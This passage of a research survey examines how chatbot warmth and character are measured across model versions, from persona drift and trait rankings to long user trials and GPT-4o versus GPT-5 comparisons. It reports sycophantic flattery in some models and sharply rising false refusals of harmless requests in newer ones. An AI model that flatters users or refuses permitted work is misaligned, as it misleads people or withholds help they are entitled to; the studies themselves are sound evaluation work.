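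Coding assistants can work with one person for hours, far longer than 15 turns. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, copied a real coding session at 12 points. In each copy, they told the model to set the task aside and answer an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy, so that no question could influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift was

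gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3. In one example, a model said it had no preference after the filler but picked Python after the coding session. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. It did not reliably reset when the coding tool condensed earlier parts of the conversation to save space.

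All 23 models read the same session, which a Claude model had produced, so for most of them the test shows the effect of reading another model's work. That is not quite the same as drifting in their own conversations. Ding and colleagues later repeated the test on 57 sessions, including some from OpenAI's coding tool. Their main judge found an average gap of only 0.165 in Claude Sonnet 5, and five judges disagreed on whether the average gap was positive or negative. They agreed better on which models drifted most. An extension in September 2026 found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, so an update may change a model's tendency to drift.

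The two studies seem to disagree about coding, possibly because they tested different kinds of replies. Lu and colleagues found little drift in replies to coding requests, while Ding and colleagues changed the subject to the model itself. A chatbot may keep its usual manner while it fixes code but show a different one when asked about itself. The activations and the judge's scores may also reflect different things. Ding and colleagues could not reproduce the change in a model's score by shifting its activations along one axis.

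Drift is also not always a loss for the user. The judge marks down a chatbot that says it likes Python, but many programmers would find that answer friendlier than a disclaimer. A tester who cares about warmth needs to score it separately from how assistant-like a reply is.

Drift also means that a single-message test can miss a difference between versions. For example, two versions might both average 2.4 on a three-point warmth scale in a new chat, but after 50 turns the old version might average 2.5 and the new one 1.9. Only a test that used long conversations would find the loss. Long conversations may also make models easier to tell apart. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns. The debates began in a similar style, but each model then developed a recognisable style of its own, which returned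 when the researchers repeated selected debates. The study compared different models, so we don't yet know whether two versions of one model would separate as clearly.

### Ranking the traits of two versions

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, compared models' characters without asking the models to describe themselves. They gave a model two traits, such as "patient" and "poetic", and instructed it to adopt one of them without saying which. The model then replied to a user's message, and an LLM judge decided which trait the reply showed. They chose a judge with little post-training, hoping it would have fewer preferences of its own.

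They drew the pairs at random from a list of 144 traits and ran 10,256 trials per model, so each trait appeared in about 142. They then converted the results into Elo ratings, like those for chatbots on Arena, but comparing the traits of a single model. Sorting the ratings ranks the traits from the one the model shows most readily to the one it avoids most.

To compare two versions, a tester can calculate Spearman's correlation between their rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

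ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of traits and d is the number of places that each trait has moved. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, ρ was 0.831. That sounds like a close match, but with 144 traits it corresponds to a typical move of about 24 places (the square root of the average d²). GPT-5.1's ranking was closer to that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.906, than to GPT-4o's. Some of the largest moves were:

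| Trait | Move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| Patient | Up 62 places |
| Conservative | Up 61 |
| Enthusiastic | Down 47 |
| Nostalgic | Down 52 |
| Idealistic | Down 62 |
| Poetic | Down 95 |

The changes fit complaints that the newer models were more businesslike, but they don't show whether warmth fell. Enthusiasm dropped sharply, while patience, which may matter more to someone in mourning, rose by even more.

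Now suppose "warm" fell from 40th place to 100th and the next 60 traits each moved up by one, with no other change. The sum of d² would be 60² + 60 = 3,660, and ρ would still be 0.993. A tester who looked only at the overall correlation would conclude that the character had hardly changed, so testers also need to check individual traits.

The rank of "warm" could fall for several reasons. The new version might choose warmth less often, or choose it just as often but express it so faintly that the judge picks the other trait. Training might also have made the model much more inclined to be patient, structured and precise, so that "warm" loses more of its contests against those traits, even if the model's ordinary replies are as kind as before. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to read the replies and score their warmth directly.

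Chance can also move a trait several places in a crowded part of the ranking, because the win rate of a trait that wins half of its 142 trials has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A developer interested only in warmth could measure it more precisely with fewer trials overall. Pairing "warm" 20 times with each of the other 143 traits would take 2,860 trials and reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

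More fundamentally, the choice may not resemble normal use, since people rarely offer a chatbot two adjectives and ask it to pick one. The names of the traits may also affect the choice. "Sycophantic" ranked among the 15 lowest traits for all nine models in the main comparison, but a model that avoids choosing the word could still flatter users who never mention it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the judge, and that they tested only single replies even though a model's personality can change during a conversation.

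### When a character changes only in some contexts

All these tests sample only a few situations, so they may miss a change in a model's character that appears only in others. Predicting where such changes will appear is part of the wider problem of anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, which Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives as one reason Anthropic needs to study its models' internal workings.

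In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its post-training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference in more realistic chat and agent tests. The experiment did not concern warmth, but it gives a reason to doubt that a trained trait will appear in every situation.

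If warmth behaves in the same way, a new version trained to comfort people who say they are grieving could do well in a test of such messages and still answer the woman with the funeral bill with a bare "$2,600", because her message looks like a percentage problem. An update could also remove warmth only from answers to practical questions, leaving the questionnaire scores and the trait ranking almost unchanged. To find such a gap, a tester could put the same bad news into a request for sympathy, an arithmetic problem, a coding problem and the fortieth message of a long chat, and compare how the old and new versions respond in each.

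## What do studies with real users add?

Most of the scores and votes described so far come from software or from people with no stake in the conversation. Only the woman with the funeral bill can say whether a reply made her feel understood and whether talking to the chatbot still seemed to help a month later. AttuneBench asked its participants how they felt, but only about one conversation at a time.

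An LLM judge can also hide disagreement between people. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared texts by GPT-4o and GPT-5 on six measures. One annotator preferred GPT-4o on four of them, and another preferred GPT-5 on all six. The LLM judge favoured GPT-5 in at least 90% of cases on every measure.

### What the questionnaires ask

Psychotherapy researchers measure the "working alliance" between client and therapist. The best-known questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory, measures whether the two agree on the goals and methods of therapy and whether they have a bond. Researchers have given adapted versions to chatbot users, but most of the evidence that the questionnaire works comes from people rating human therapists. Some items may mean something different when the therapist is software, particularly those about whether the therapist likes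 the client.

The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, published in 2024, is more likely to be valid for chatbots because its designers wrote it for interactive systems. Its ten items cover how emotionally responsive the system is and whether users feel understood by it and able to trust it. But a scale that can distinguish an empathetic system from an indifferent one may not detect the smaller difference between two versions of a chatbot.

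Many studies adapt items from research on human relationships. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week to rate statements such as "I felt that the AI really understands me" from 0 to 100. Ratings of understanding, connection and responsiveness correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.79, so the researchers combined them. The correlations show that people answered consistently, but not that feeling understood by a chatbot is the same experience as feeling understood by a friend.

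Wellbeing scales avoid this problem because their questions are about the person's life and don't mention the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues used established scales for loneliness, social connectedness, general wellbeing, and depression and anxiety. The loneliness scale includes items on feeling left out or lacking companionship. Such scales need no adaptation for chatbot users, but they may be slow to register a change. A few minutes a day with a chatbot is a small part of most people's lives, so it could affect their loneliness by too little to detect.

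### How a label changes perceived empathy

People rate a reply differently depending on who they believe wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked participants to describe a complex situation in their lives. Each participant later read a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers labeled each reply as coming from a person or from Bing Chat, sometimes falsely, so that they could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

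The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, from a statistics course that reanalysed the study's data, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*:

| Rating | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy of the reply | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| Connection to the responder | 3.94 | 4.88 |

The effect on feeling heard was about half a standard deviation. The label lowered feelings of connection about three times as much as it lowered ratings of accuracy, so a study of warmth probably needs blinding even more than a study of correctness does.

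Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, by 0.57 points, regardless of how they were labelled. Labelling a reply as AI reduced how heard people felt by slightly more than that. When the labels were truthful, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt about equally heard by AI and human replies, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

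Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI had written every reply, but participants rated those labelled as human as more empathetic and supportive. They gave "human" replies lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped. The penalty came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, so an AI label would probably lower ratings of the sentence of condolence to the bereaved woman more than ratings of the arithmetic.

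The penalty is sometimes smaller. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, labelling advice as AI-written lowered empathy ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation but did not affect how easy people found it to understand. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, outside observers preferred AI replies even when they knew which ones were AI-written.

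These experiments compared human and AI labels, whereas a study of two chatbot versions would compare two AIs. They still give a reason to hide version names from participants. If a label can make the same words seem less caring, the name "GPT-5" could have a similar effect on someone who has just lost access to GPT-4o.

### Getting the partner you asked for

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied a situation closer to lost choice. In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which it was, and let them chat for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

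Among the 529 people who talked to an AI, those who had chosen it reported more empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than those who had asked for a human. An LLM judge found no difference in empathy between the AI's replies to the two groups. A user survey could therefore show a difference in perceived empathy even when a test of the text would correctly show none.

The experiments don't establish that being denied their choice makes people find a chatbot colder. People who chose the AI already thought better of it, and that alone could explain their higher ratings. The conversations with humans offer a partial check. People who had asked for an AI and got a human rated the conversation about the same as people who had asked for a human. If disappointment generally spoiled conversations, the first group should have given lower ratings.

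People can also ask for one thing and rate another more highly. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a misfortune, then read a reply from that source. They chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. Similarly, a user might sincerely want GPT-4o back and still prefer GPT-5's replies in a blind test.

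### Blind tests of GPT-4o and GPT-5

An anonymous developer, known on X as @flowersslop, published a blind test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o in August 2025. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*, visitors chose between two replies to the same prompt in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then learned which model they had favoured. Among people who posted their results, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5.

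A single visitor could learn something useful about their own taste from the site. Someone with no preference would pick the same model in at least 15 of 20 rounds only about 4% of the time, so that result suggests a real preference. The five-round version was much less informative, because someone with no preference would pick the same model all five times in one of every 16 attempts.

We can't infer what ChatGPT's users preferred overall from the posted results, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to share the result. Someone who had loudly defended GPT-4o, for example, might not have posted that they picked GPT-5. Like Arena, the test also measured the appeal of isolated replies, not rapport.

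The developer had told both models to write short replies without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart. This helped keep the test blind, but if users missed GPT-4o's long replies, it also removed part of what they missed. Any blind comparison of versions faces this trade-off, since regular users may recognise a familiar style without a label.

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data, ran a more controlled comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations, including sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. They saw replies from both models, labeled A and B in random order, with each model's usual formatting. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie.

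Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of roughly 774 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56%. Surge AI calls the result a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, but it is also compatible with no preference. It does make a large overall preference for either model unlikely, at least among these evaluators and on these topics.

The evaluators' comments were more informative than the total. Evaluators flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's. They often found GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent and less robotic. But some felt that GPT-4o was trying to end the conversation, and that GPT-5 seemed a better listener because it asked follow-up questions. One evaluator felt that GPT-4o had noticed the vulnerability in a message and replied like a friend. Another had wanted practical advice and disliked the "emotional padding".

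### Trials that last for weeks

Blind tests show what people like at first. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to learn whether they keep liking it and whether it helps them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The two voices differed in what they said as well as how they sounded, because the engaging one had instructions to be more responsive and expressive.

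The trial came closest to testing warmth when it compared the two voices. Relative to text and adjusted for time spent, the coefficients for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, were −0.03 with the engaging voice and −0.04 with the neutral one. For emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, they were −0.11 and −0.07. These effects are small, and the engaging voice had no obvious advantage for loneliness.

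People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the researchers did not assign usage at random, so people having a bad month may have become lonely first and then talked to the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues caution that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so changes over the whole group could be due to holidays or the season.

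Few participants became dependent. After the first week, average dependence was only 1.45 on the five-point scale, so it would have been hard to detect whether a version reduced dependence.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested manner more directly. They assigned about 400 people to each of five settings, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, and each person kept the same setting for four weeks. The method was hard for participants to override. In simulated tests, asking the model to change its manner partway through a conversation had little effect even at stronger settings. The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models with those who had relationship-avoiding ones:

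| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking models |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | No clear difference (+0.2) |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Positive mood after a conversation, in percentage points | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks, in standard deviations | 0.00 |
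| Social health after four weeks, in standard deviations | No clear difference (+0.04) |

The trial found an effect on how much users liked the chatbot but no detectable effect on their wellbeing. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects over four weeks.

The relationship also changed in ways that a single rating would miss. Feelings of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all the models, and fell faster with relationship-seeking ones. Sadness about conversations ending rose by 1.9 points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead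 of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

They also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. A separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to a model only once were about half as likely to say goodbye. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that politeness alone doesn't explain the goodbyes.

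For a developer, the change in first impressions may matter most. The relationship-seeking models' early advantage in engagement shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. A survey in the first week after an update could therefore overstate how much a cooler version will bother people later, or how much they will enjoy a warmer one.

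Other trials also found little lasting benefit from friendly chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of 296 first-year students, who either texted another student, talked to a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal every day. The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, and students reported less negative mood after using it than after journaling. But only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

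In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days and found no difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. The trial had 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so it could have missed a small effect. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

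Some evidence does point to an effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. That study was observational, so unhappy or isolated people may have been more likely to keep using a companion. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers stronger evidence of harm, specifically from sycophancy. It includes a trial that randomly assigned people to sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and found that sycophantic AI worsened how people felt about dealing with other humans.

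Shi, Fang and colleagues reanalysed the trial of 981 people and found that daily conversations with a chatbot made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. If using a chatbot changes what people want from one, their later approval is not independent evidence that it was good for them.

### How to isolate the effect of an update

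None of these trials replaced a chatbot that people already relied on. A developer could test that directly:

1. Recruit regular users of the current version, and record how much they like it and how they are doing.
2. Randomly assign half to keep the current version and half to get the new one, without announcing the switch. Give both groups the same features, memory settings and system prompt, except where these are part of the update.
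3. Leave both versions unchanged for at least six weeks.
4. Ask about liking after some conversations, feeling understood each week, and loneliness and wellbeing at the start and end.
5. At the end, ask people which version they think they had. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed.

The effect of the update on any measure is the change in the new-version group minus the change in the other group:

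effect = (new, after − new, before) − (old, after − old, before)

Suppose average liking falls from 72 to 64 with the new version and from 72 to 70 with the old one. The effect is −8 − (−2), or −6 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the season or boredom with questionnaires.

Not announcing the switch removes most of the anger at losing a choice, because neither group has been told that it lost one. To measure that anger, the developer could add a third group that gets the new version with an announcement. If liking averages 70 with the old version, 66 with the new version and 59 with the new version plus the announcement, the new version lowers liking by 4 points and the announcement lowers it by another 7. Surveys before and after a public launch would show a drop of 11 points, and a developer might attribute all of it to tone.

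Novelty can make a new version seem better for a few days, and users' old habits can make it seem worse, but both effects should fade. A gap between versions that remains in week six is therefore more likely to come from the new version's manner. A shrinking gap is ambiguous, because Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of a warm manner also fades.

Newcomers could help to resolve this because they have no habits to unlearn. The developer could randomly assign them to the same two versions. If newcomers like both equally but regular users dislike the new one, the likely problem is lost coordination rather than lost warmth. The comparison is imperfect because regular users may have stayed partly out of an unusual fondness for the old version's tone.

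The analysis has to include people who stop using the chatbot. Suppose 10% of the people given the new version would rate it 20 out of 100 and the rest would rate it 70. The true average is 65, but if the unhappy users leave and don't answer the survey, the measured average is 70, which hides the loss. The trial should keep surveying people after they leave and count leaving as an outcome.

Detecting small effects on wellbeing would take many participants. With two equal groups and the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would require about 1,600 people per group. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier scores cuts this number by 64%, to just under 600. Recruitment would not be the main obstacle for a chatbot with millions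 of users.

OpenAI's A/B tests already do part of this. If the April 2025 test had run several weeks longer and included a wellbeing questionnaire, it might have shown whether the people who liked the flattering version were any better off.

### Switching people without telling them

Secrecy makes the trial informative but also hard to justify. Lai describes people who had built their work around GPT-4o and objected to losing it without warning. A secret trial would deliberately take a familiar model away from its participants in the same way. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night might find it suddenly distant and wonder what they had said wrong.

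A developer could reply that ordinary updates already change a chatbot's tone for everyone, sometimes with little notice, while a trial exposes only a small group. If the new version is harmful, a trial limits the damage and makes it more likely that someone will notice. This is a good argument for testing before a full launch, but not for leaving the participants uninformed.

Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, gave participants a button to end a session and report harm, and explained the research at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they enjoyed the study. But they had signed up to meet a new research chatbot, and the study did not alter a companion they already had.

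One compromise is to ask for consent without revealing the timing. Volunteers would agree that their version might change at some point over three months, and the developer would choose the date at random, so they would not know which version they were using. However, volunteers may watch for changes, and the most attached users may refuse to take part.

Excluding people who are in crisis or heavily dependent on the chatbot would protect them but also make the results less relevant to the users an update might hurt most. The developer could instead let any participant return to the old version at once, without giving a reason, and treat each request as evidence about the new one.

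## Did the models that replaced GPT-4o lose their warmth?

Two studies from early 2026 tested GPT-4o's successors by sending the same prompts to old and new models and scoring the replies. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, found no measurable loss of empathy, while *When Better Means Less* (2026) reports that the newer models were less expressive, less creative and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The studies tested different models for different qualities, so both could be right.

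### Fourteen scripted conversations

Keeman and Keeman compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. The study also included the reasoning model o4-mini, because a configuration error had put it in GPT-4o's place. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with ten messages in each. Eight conversations were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six were about companionship, such as a lonely retiree's daily check-in. Each model went through every conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies in total. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied.

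An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, with the earlier messages in view. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the models were really the same:

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
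| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | <0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

Average empathy scores differed by only a tenth of a point, and GPT-4o had the lowest. The newer models were better at recognising and responding to signs of danger (crisis detection), but worse at avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical questions to professionals (advice safety). In the conversation about panic attacks, advice safety fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy.

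The fall in advice safety has some outside support. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also found that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI objected that the group had used the programming interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and had run the test before improvements made in early October 2025. Both objections also apply to Keeman and Keeman's study, which used the same interface and a version of GPT-5-mini from August 2025.

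### Scoring each turn

An average over a whole conversation can hide a brief drop in scores, so Keeman and Keeman also averaged the five runs at each turn. Their scripts move through four stages: disclosure (turns 1 to 3), pressure for advice (4 and 5), growing attachment (6 and 7) and resolution (8 to 10). Most scores recover in the last stage, which raises the average for the conversation.

In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm confides in the chatbot. GPT-4o's average crisis-detection score of 6.76 for the whole conversation hides much lower scores at turns 2 and 3. There it averaged 3.6, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis. It averaged about 7.6 over the other eight turns. GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

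The figure of 3.6 is rough, because the five runs had a standard deviation of 3.3, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between the two models on this script had a p-value of 0.036, above the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that Keeman and Keeman set for comparing pairs of models. But other scripts showed similar gaps. In the lonely retiree script, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at about 9.9.

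Turn-by-turn scoring could reveal a loss of warmth in the same way. For example, two versions might both offer condolences to the woman with the funeral bill, but one might reply curtly to her sixth message, when she mentions clearing out her mother's flat. If that reply scores three points lower, the average over ten turns drops by only 0.3. Keeman and Keeman found no such dips in empathy; scores stayed level through all four stages for all three models.

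### How much the empathy result shows

A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, because a small study may miss it. Sample size is not the main problem here, though. The standard deviation of the empathy scores was 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, with 70 conversations each. If we treat the conversations as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.73²/70 + 0.63²/70) ≈ 0.115

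GPT-5-mini's lead of 0.10 points therefore has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.33. Other scripts might give different results, but a loss of even half a point on these 14 is very unlikely. It is harder to tell whether the scale could measure what users said they missed.

All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which suggests a ceiling effect. The rubric also covers only part of what people mean by warmth, because it defines empathy as attunement, validation and reflection of the user's emotional state. A courteous counsellor and a close friend could both score 9. Surge AI described much the same contrast after its blind comparison, calling GPT-4o a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 a "polite professional".

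The system prompt may have hidden a difference as well. Keeman and Keeman say that they measured the models' default behaviour, but their prompt told every model to "be warm". Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that one added instruction can close a gap between models. They had models talk with a simulated user in distress, and an LLM judge scored from 1 to 10 how well each model held back advice when the user wanted to be heard. With an ordinary support prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 8.27 and GPT-5 scored 5.91. When the prompt also told the models to reflect and validate, and to give advice only on request, GPT-4.1 scored 9.02 and GPT-5 scored 9.32.

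Keeman and Keeman did not quite compare ChatGPT's GPT-4o with the model that replaced it. Their copy of GPT-4o dated from August 2024 and lacked the later updates to the ChatGPT version. They call GPT-5-mini the default for free users, but according to OpenAI's release notes, the full GPT-5 became the default for all logged-in users. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, its everyday chat model was GPT-5.2 Instant.

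All the scores came from EmpathyC rather than human raters, and nobody has yet independently validated the tool against expert ratings. The first author's company developed it, an interest that Keeman and Keeman disclose. Their finding that clinical scores reveal what users overlook makes such a tool look useful, but they also reported that GPT-4o didn't score higher for empathy, although they had expected it to.

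Relying on one automated scorer is a weakness, no matter who owns it. In Huang, Liu and colleagues' study, scores varied about 15 times as much between different judge models as between repeat readings by the same judge. Running each script five times reduces the effect of randomness in the replies but doesn't show how another judge would have scored them.

The gap between reported and measured empathy is therefore less clear than Keeman and Keeman suggest. The reports are posts by people who chose to protest about the version of GPT-4o they had used, while the measurements are automated scores for an older GPT-4o and a smaller successor. The two could differ because users were wrong about empathy, because the scale didn't capture what they noticed, or because the posts and scores concern different models.

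### Did users remember the best moments?

Keeman and Keeman's own explanation is that users remembered GPT-4o's best replies. They base this on the peak-end rule from psychology, which says that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's, so it may have written more outstanding replies, which users remembered, and more poor replies in crises, which users were in no state to notice.

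The accidental third model, o4-mini, is a problem for this theory because its empathy scores varied even more, with a standard deviation of 0.81, yet it never attracted the same devotion. Keeman and Keeman reply that o4-mini was mainly for developers, so few people saw its best moments. But it was also available in ChatGPT, where OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o. Far fewer people probably confided in it, so the lack of devotion neither refutes nor supports the theory.

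The difference in spread is also weak evidence. Keeman and Keeman report significant differences in variance for crisis detection, reliability and the overall trust score, but not for empathy. The ratio of the empathy variances for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini is 0.73²/0.63², or about 1.34, which could easily arise by chance with 70 conversations each. GPT-4o also averaged 8.73 on a scale that stops at 10, so it had little room for high peaks. Some of the spread may come from doing better on some scripts than others, rather than from occasionally surprising one user.

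Bad moments may matter more than good ones. Suh and colleagues found that a single poor turn was associated with a much lower rating for the whole conversation. A researcher could test the theory directly by asking people to rate each reply as it arrives, then rate the chatbot a week later. If the theory is right, the best reply's rating should help predict the later rating, even after accounting for the average rating across replies.

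### Fewer exclamation marks and more refusals

*When Better Means Less* used models much closer to the ones in dispute. It compared *chatgpt-4o-latest*, the updated version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to programmers, with the chat versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that were to replace it. The three models produced 2,310 replies on 2 February 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI removed the old model. The prompts were 41 questions, nine multi-turn scenarios, and 60 further questions designed to catch false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request.

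Benchmark scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.135). LLM judges rated the quality of answers to the same questions differently, but the effect was negligible (0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations).

The clearest change in tone was that the newer models used up to 33 times fewer exclamation marks than GPT-4o. The standardised effect was more modest, at 0.40 standard deviations. Both figures can be true if some of GPT-4o's replies were full of exclamation marks and many had few or none.

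OpenAI made at least some of this change deliberately, so that part is not a tone regression. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5 less effusive and cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. Exclamation marks are also a poor measure of warmth, as the party-emoji reply to the bereaved woman showed.

Keeman and Keeman cite a 2024 study by Welivita and Pu in which GPT-4's replies scored about 31% higher for empathy than human ones. The advantage came more from flattery, emojis and generic reassurance than from a deeper understanding of the person. If users judge chatbots by these features, a plainer style could make a model seem less empathetic even if its score on a clinical rubric stayed the same. That would reconcile much of the two studies' evidence.

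The other large changes were in what the models would do. The share of replies that fully engaged with a creative request by producing original content fell from 34.3% to 5.1%. A user who had been writing a novel with GPT-4o could reasonably feel that their writing partner had lost interest, even if the new model was friendly.

False refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.7% under automatic scoring. When five LLM judges from four providers scored the replies and borderline refusals were also counted, the rate rose from 15.2% to 42.8%. Both increases are large, but the first is more than fourfold and the second less than threefold. The automatic figures come from 527 replies across all the models, about three per question from each, so 4.0% is roughly seven refusals and 17.7% roughly 31. Because the questions were repeated, this is weaker evidence than replies to 527 different questions.

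A different test also suggests that GPT-5 was more cautious than GPT-4o. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores of 17.67 for GPT-4o and 11.34 for GPT-5 on 166 prompts in categories that models typically refuse. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals. The prompts were not harmless, so refusing more of them could be an improvement. OpenAI's March 2026 promise of fewer dead ends and caveats is better evidence of excessive caution.

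*When Better Means Less* proposes that "interpretive maximalism" causes both the refusals and the loss of creativity. In this explanation, the newer models react to alarming keywords instead of considering what a request means. A tester could check this by rewording harmless requests. If a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program but will explain how to "close" it, the word "kill" probably caused the refusal. Comparing three finished models isn't enough to identify the cause, because OpenAI may have changed many parts of their training at once.

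The study's origins are as relevant as those of Keeman and Keeman's study. Its record lists two affiliations, "Independent Researcher" and Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The code repository is tagged keep4o, and its description mentions the lost creativity and added refusals but not the improvements. The paper's abstract is more balanced because it reports that the newer models were significantly better at engaging with users and keeping track of context over several turns.

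Surge AI's evaluators similarly praised GPT-5's follow-up questions but found them formulaic. GPT-5 often ended its replies by offering to draft a note or suggest an outline. People can enjoy being asked what they want next and still tire of the same wording.

### When advice feels cold

Unsolicited advice may explain some complaints that neither study can. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, list it among the habits that stop people from feeling heard. If the woman with the funeral bill writes that she can't think straight, five tips for managing grief might seem colder than one sentence of sympathy. Surge AI's evaluators criticised both GPT-4o and GPT-5 for offering solutions when they wanted to vent.

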